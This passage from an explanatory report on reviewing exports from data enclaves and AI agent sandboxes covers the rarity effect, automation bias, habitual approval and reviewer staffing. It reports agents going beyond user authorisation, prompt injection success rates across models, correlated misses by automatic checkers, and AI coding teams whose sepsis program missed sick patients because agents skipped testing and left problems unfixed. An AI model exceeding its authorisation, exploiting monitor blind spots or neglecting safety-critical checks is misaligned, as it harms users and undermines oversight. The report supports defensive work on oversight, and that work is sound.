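d′ = z(share of targets reported) − z(share of false alarms)

where z converts a percentage into a distance on the normal curve. In this invented example, a reviewer's ability stays the same and only the threshold for reporting a problem rises:

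| Threshold | Harmful exports missed | Harmless exports flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 7% | 16% | 2.5 |
| Higher | 31% | 2.3% | 2.5 |

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting a target rose sharply, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. The true shift in thresholds may be smaller than the pooled estimate, because the smaller studies tended to report the largest shifts. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, so they are weak evidence about a queue with one harmful export in 10,000.

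Reviewers can have a reason other than carelessness to raise the threshold. Suppose 50 of 10,000 exports are harmful. At the lower threshold in the table, a reviewer misses about three of them and wrongly flags about 1,580 harmless exports. At the higher threshold, the reviewer misses about 15 but wrongly flags only about 230. The higher threshold produces far fewer total errors, so an employer who rewards overall accuracy will encourage reviewers to miss more harmful exports.

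Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss targets more often when they are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls, and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. People did worse when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect.

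This result does not necessarily contradict the pooled studies. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone whose attention lapses reports fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms, which can look much like a higher threshold. The result also comes from only one experiment, which relied on people to notice and admit that they were daydreaming.

### Trusting an automatic result

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Members of the public worried that SACRO's green results would have this effect on checkers, but the project's trials did not measure it.

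A reviewer who relies too much on software may still do better with it than without it. In an early test of Claude Code's automatic checker, Anthropic found that the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Suppose a program misses 17 of 100 harmful exports, a person working alone misses 20, and the person upholds every correct warning from the program. If the person checks the other exports as carefully as they would alone, only about three harmful ones get out. If the program's approval makes the person half as likely to notice a problem, about ten get out. If the person accepts every approval without looking, 17 get out, which is still fewer than 20.

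The balance changes if the program is worse than the person, or if it is bad at detecting one kind of export that an attacker can choose. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its checker had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A person who knew what the user meant could catch that mistake, but only if they checked the export even though the program had approved it.

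An enclave could measure automation bias by planting the same harmful files with and without a green result from the automated check, and comparing how often checkers stop them in each case.

### Habitual approval

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier figure was 93%. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Showing carelessness requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

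In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers had less to lose in a test environment than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the automatic checker that did so well. But the testers' miss rate was so high that real users could be several times more careful and still approve many dangerous commands.

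Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The mammogram experts showed no such decline. One difference is that the experts were doing the job they had trained for, while the requests interrupted the testers' main task. Some of the drop may also be because people who approve quickly get through more requests, and so are more likely to reach 50.

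Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different solution rather than because they noticed a danger, but they at least appear to read the plans.

Many users also set up their tools to avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 48% of active command-line users have saved rules that allow practically any command. A company that relies on its staff to review each request should check how many of its staff still see the requests.

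### How many reviewers would agents need?

Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each makes 30 exports a day. At three minutes per export, reviewing all 6,000 takes 300 hours, or about 43 people working seven hours each. Two reviewers per export would require 86 people, slightly more than the estimate that led UK Biobank to choose software.

If the company hires only 20 reviewers, they will have 84 seconds for each export. They may keep up with the queue, but only by reading less of each file.

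Each of the 43 reviewers would read about 140 exports a day. If one export in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer would see one about every 71 working days. Reviewers would therefore approve many routine exports and very rarely see a harmful one, which are the conditions in which people did worst in the experiments.

### What does a second checker add?

If two checkers each miss 20% of harmful exports and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%:

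0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

But the second number should be the share that the second checker misses among the exports the first has already missed. These are likely to be the harder ones. If the second checker misses half of them, 10% get past both:

0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10

Anthropic's experiment shows how large this difference can be, because a tester and the automatic checker judged each command separately:

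| | Automatic checker blocked it | Automatic checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automatic checker blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding the testers' decisions would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers never saw the automatic result, so automation bias can't explain the difference in refusal rates. The commands that got past the software were also harder for people to recognise.

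Experiments on pairs of people are less conclusive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher reduced the rarity effect and another in which it did not. In English breast screening, two experts read every mammogram independently. In a trial there, the two read each batch in opposite orders so that they wouldn't both reach the same woman's images at the end of a session. This made no difference in short sessions, as expected if the experts' performance wasn't declining during them.

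Green and colleagues recommend that the second checker see only what the first has passed. This may make the second checker overconfident, and it also makes harmful exports rarer in the queue. In the earlier example of 50 harmful exports among 10,000, the second checker would see ten among 9,761, so the rate would fall from one in 200 to about one in 976. If that rarity further raises the second checker's threshold for flagging an export, that person will miss more of those ten than someone who saw the original queue.

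Independent checking, as at OpenSAFELY, avoids both problems but takes more time, because the second checker also reads exports the first one rejects.

### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

A company could have AI models review the exports instead of hiring dozens of people. Several copies of one model would catch little that a single copy misses, because they have the same weaknesses.

A test of Anthropic's automatic checker suggests that similar reviewers miss many of the same attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding tasks. Anthropic then improved the checker, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version missed about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but only about 2% of those the old one had caught. Running both versions would therefore give a company much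 less protection than if their misses were independent.

Models from different companies should overlap less in what they miss, but they can still share weaknesses. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. It had developed the attacks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Without extra safeguards, they also worked in 19% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They worked in 0.09% of attempts on Anthropic's newer models. With Codex's reviewer agent turned on, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 5.8%, so about three in ten of the otherwise successful attacks still got through. The tests measured attacks on agents rather than two models reviewing the same file, but they show that models from different companies aren't necessarily independent.

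A company can measure the overlap directly by giving both models the same planted exports and counting how many of the first model's misses the second catches.

AI reviewers may also leave a problem for someone else to deal with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

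The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, and about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix the problem. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

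Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager do the review. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

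In a second task, building a news recommender, the gap was smaller and the same behaviours explained it less clearly. All the models were Anthropic's, and none of the tasks involved checking exports. Still, a company that uses several AI reviewers has good reason to make one of them responsible for the whole export, instead of giving each a part and assuming one will notice how the parts combine.

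### Which remedies work?

**Making fewer and simpler exports** is the most dependable way to reduce reviewers' workload, because halving the number of exports halves the reviewing time. Green and colleagues suggest letting researchers on the same project share screens, so they don't have to export every intermediate table to discuss it. Similarly, a user could look at an agent's drafts inside the sandbox and export only the final version. A company could also ask users to approve one plan instead of 50 commands, as long as software outside the agent's control holds the agent to the plan.

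**Triage.** Suppose software could clear 85% of the 6,000 agent exports, the share of enclave requests that Alves and Ritchie consider routine. That would leave 900 for people to check. At three minutes each, these would take 45 hours, or between six and seven people. But they would probably be harder to check than the exports the software cleared, and at ten minutes each they would need about 21 people.

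Triage can also reduce the rarity effect. In the earlier example, about one in six of the first checker's flags is correct, so a person who reviews only the flagged files sees real problems far more often, but never sees the ones the first check missed.

Green and colleagues suggest that researchers could sort their own requests into easy and difficult ones, though they know of no organisation that requires it. Agents shouldn't sort their own requests, because a manipulated agent could label a stolen file as routine.

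**Limits on shifts and queues.** The airport and breast-screening studies give little support for compulsory breaks every 20 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose the length of their sessions. For permission requests, the number a person has already answered may matter more than how long they have been working, so a company could limit that number and pass further requests to someone else. When the queue is full, the safest response is to make the agents wait, because if reviewers have to speed up, the volume of the agents' output determines how carefully they read.

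To make people search more carefully, researchers have forced them to wait before answering, recorded them on video, and used eye tracking to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. According to Becker and colleagues, none of these methods removed the rarity effect. A compulsory delay before the "approve" button becomes active is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Planted files can be used to measure how many problems reviewers miss, and they can also help reviewers find real ones. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary images. When 50 images that all contained a T were added to 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the real targets, without a significant rise in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an older experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which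 bursts of frequent targets also improved detection but increased false alarms. The other changes they tried, including having two people search together, did not improve detection.

How much planted items help reviewers depends on what the items look like. When Becker and colleagues had students search for both Ts and Os but planted only one of the two letters, the students got no better at finding the other. Planted passwords may therefore help reviewers notice passwords but not a table that exposes one company's turnover.

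Planting enough files also takes up a lot of reviewers' time. If 0.5% of the 6,000 daily exports are harmful, the company would have to plant about 630 more to raise the rate reviewers see to 10%. Reviewing these would take nearly 32 hours a day, the work of four to five people. Planting them only in the smaller queue that remains after triage would take less time.

Reviewers should learn the result after each planted file, if only so that they don't spend time reporting it. The case for immediate feedback on every real export is less clear. Caruso and colleagues found that the rarity effect was stronger in experiments with feedback after every search, perhaps because people kept hearing that they had been right to find nothing.

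A second reviewer is most useful for exports that could do serious harm, where even a modest reduction in misses is worth the time. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision, and should have different skills or information. For a table of company turnovers, one reviewer could run the dominance test on the original records while the other looks for related tables that are already public.
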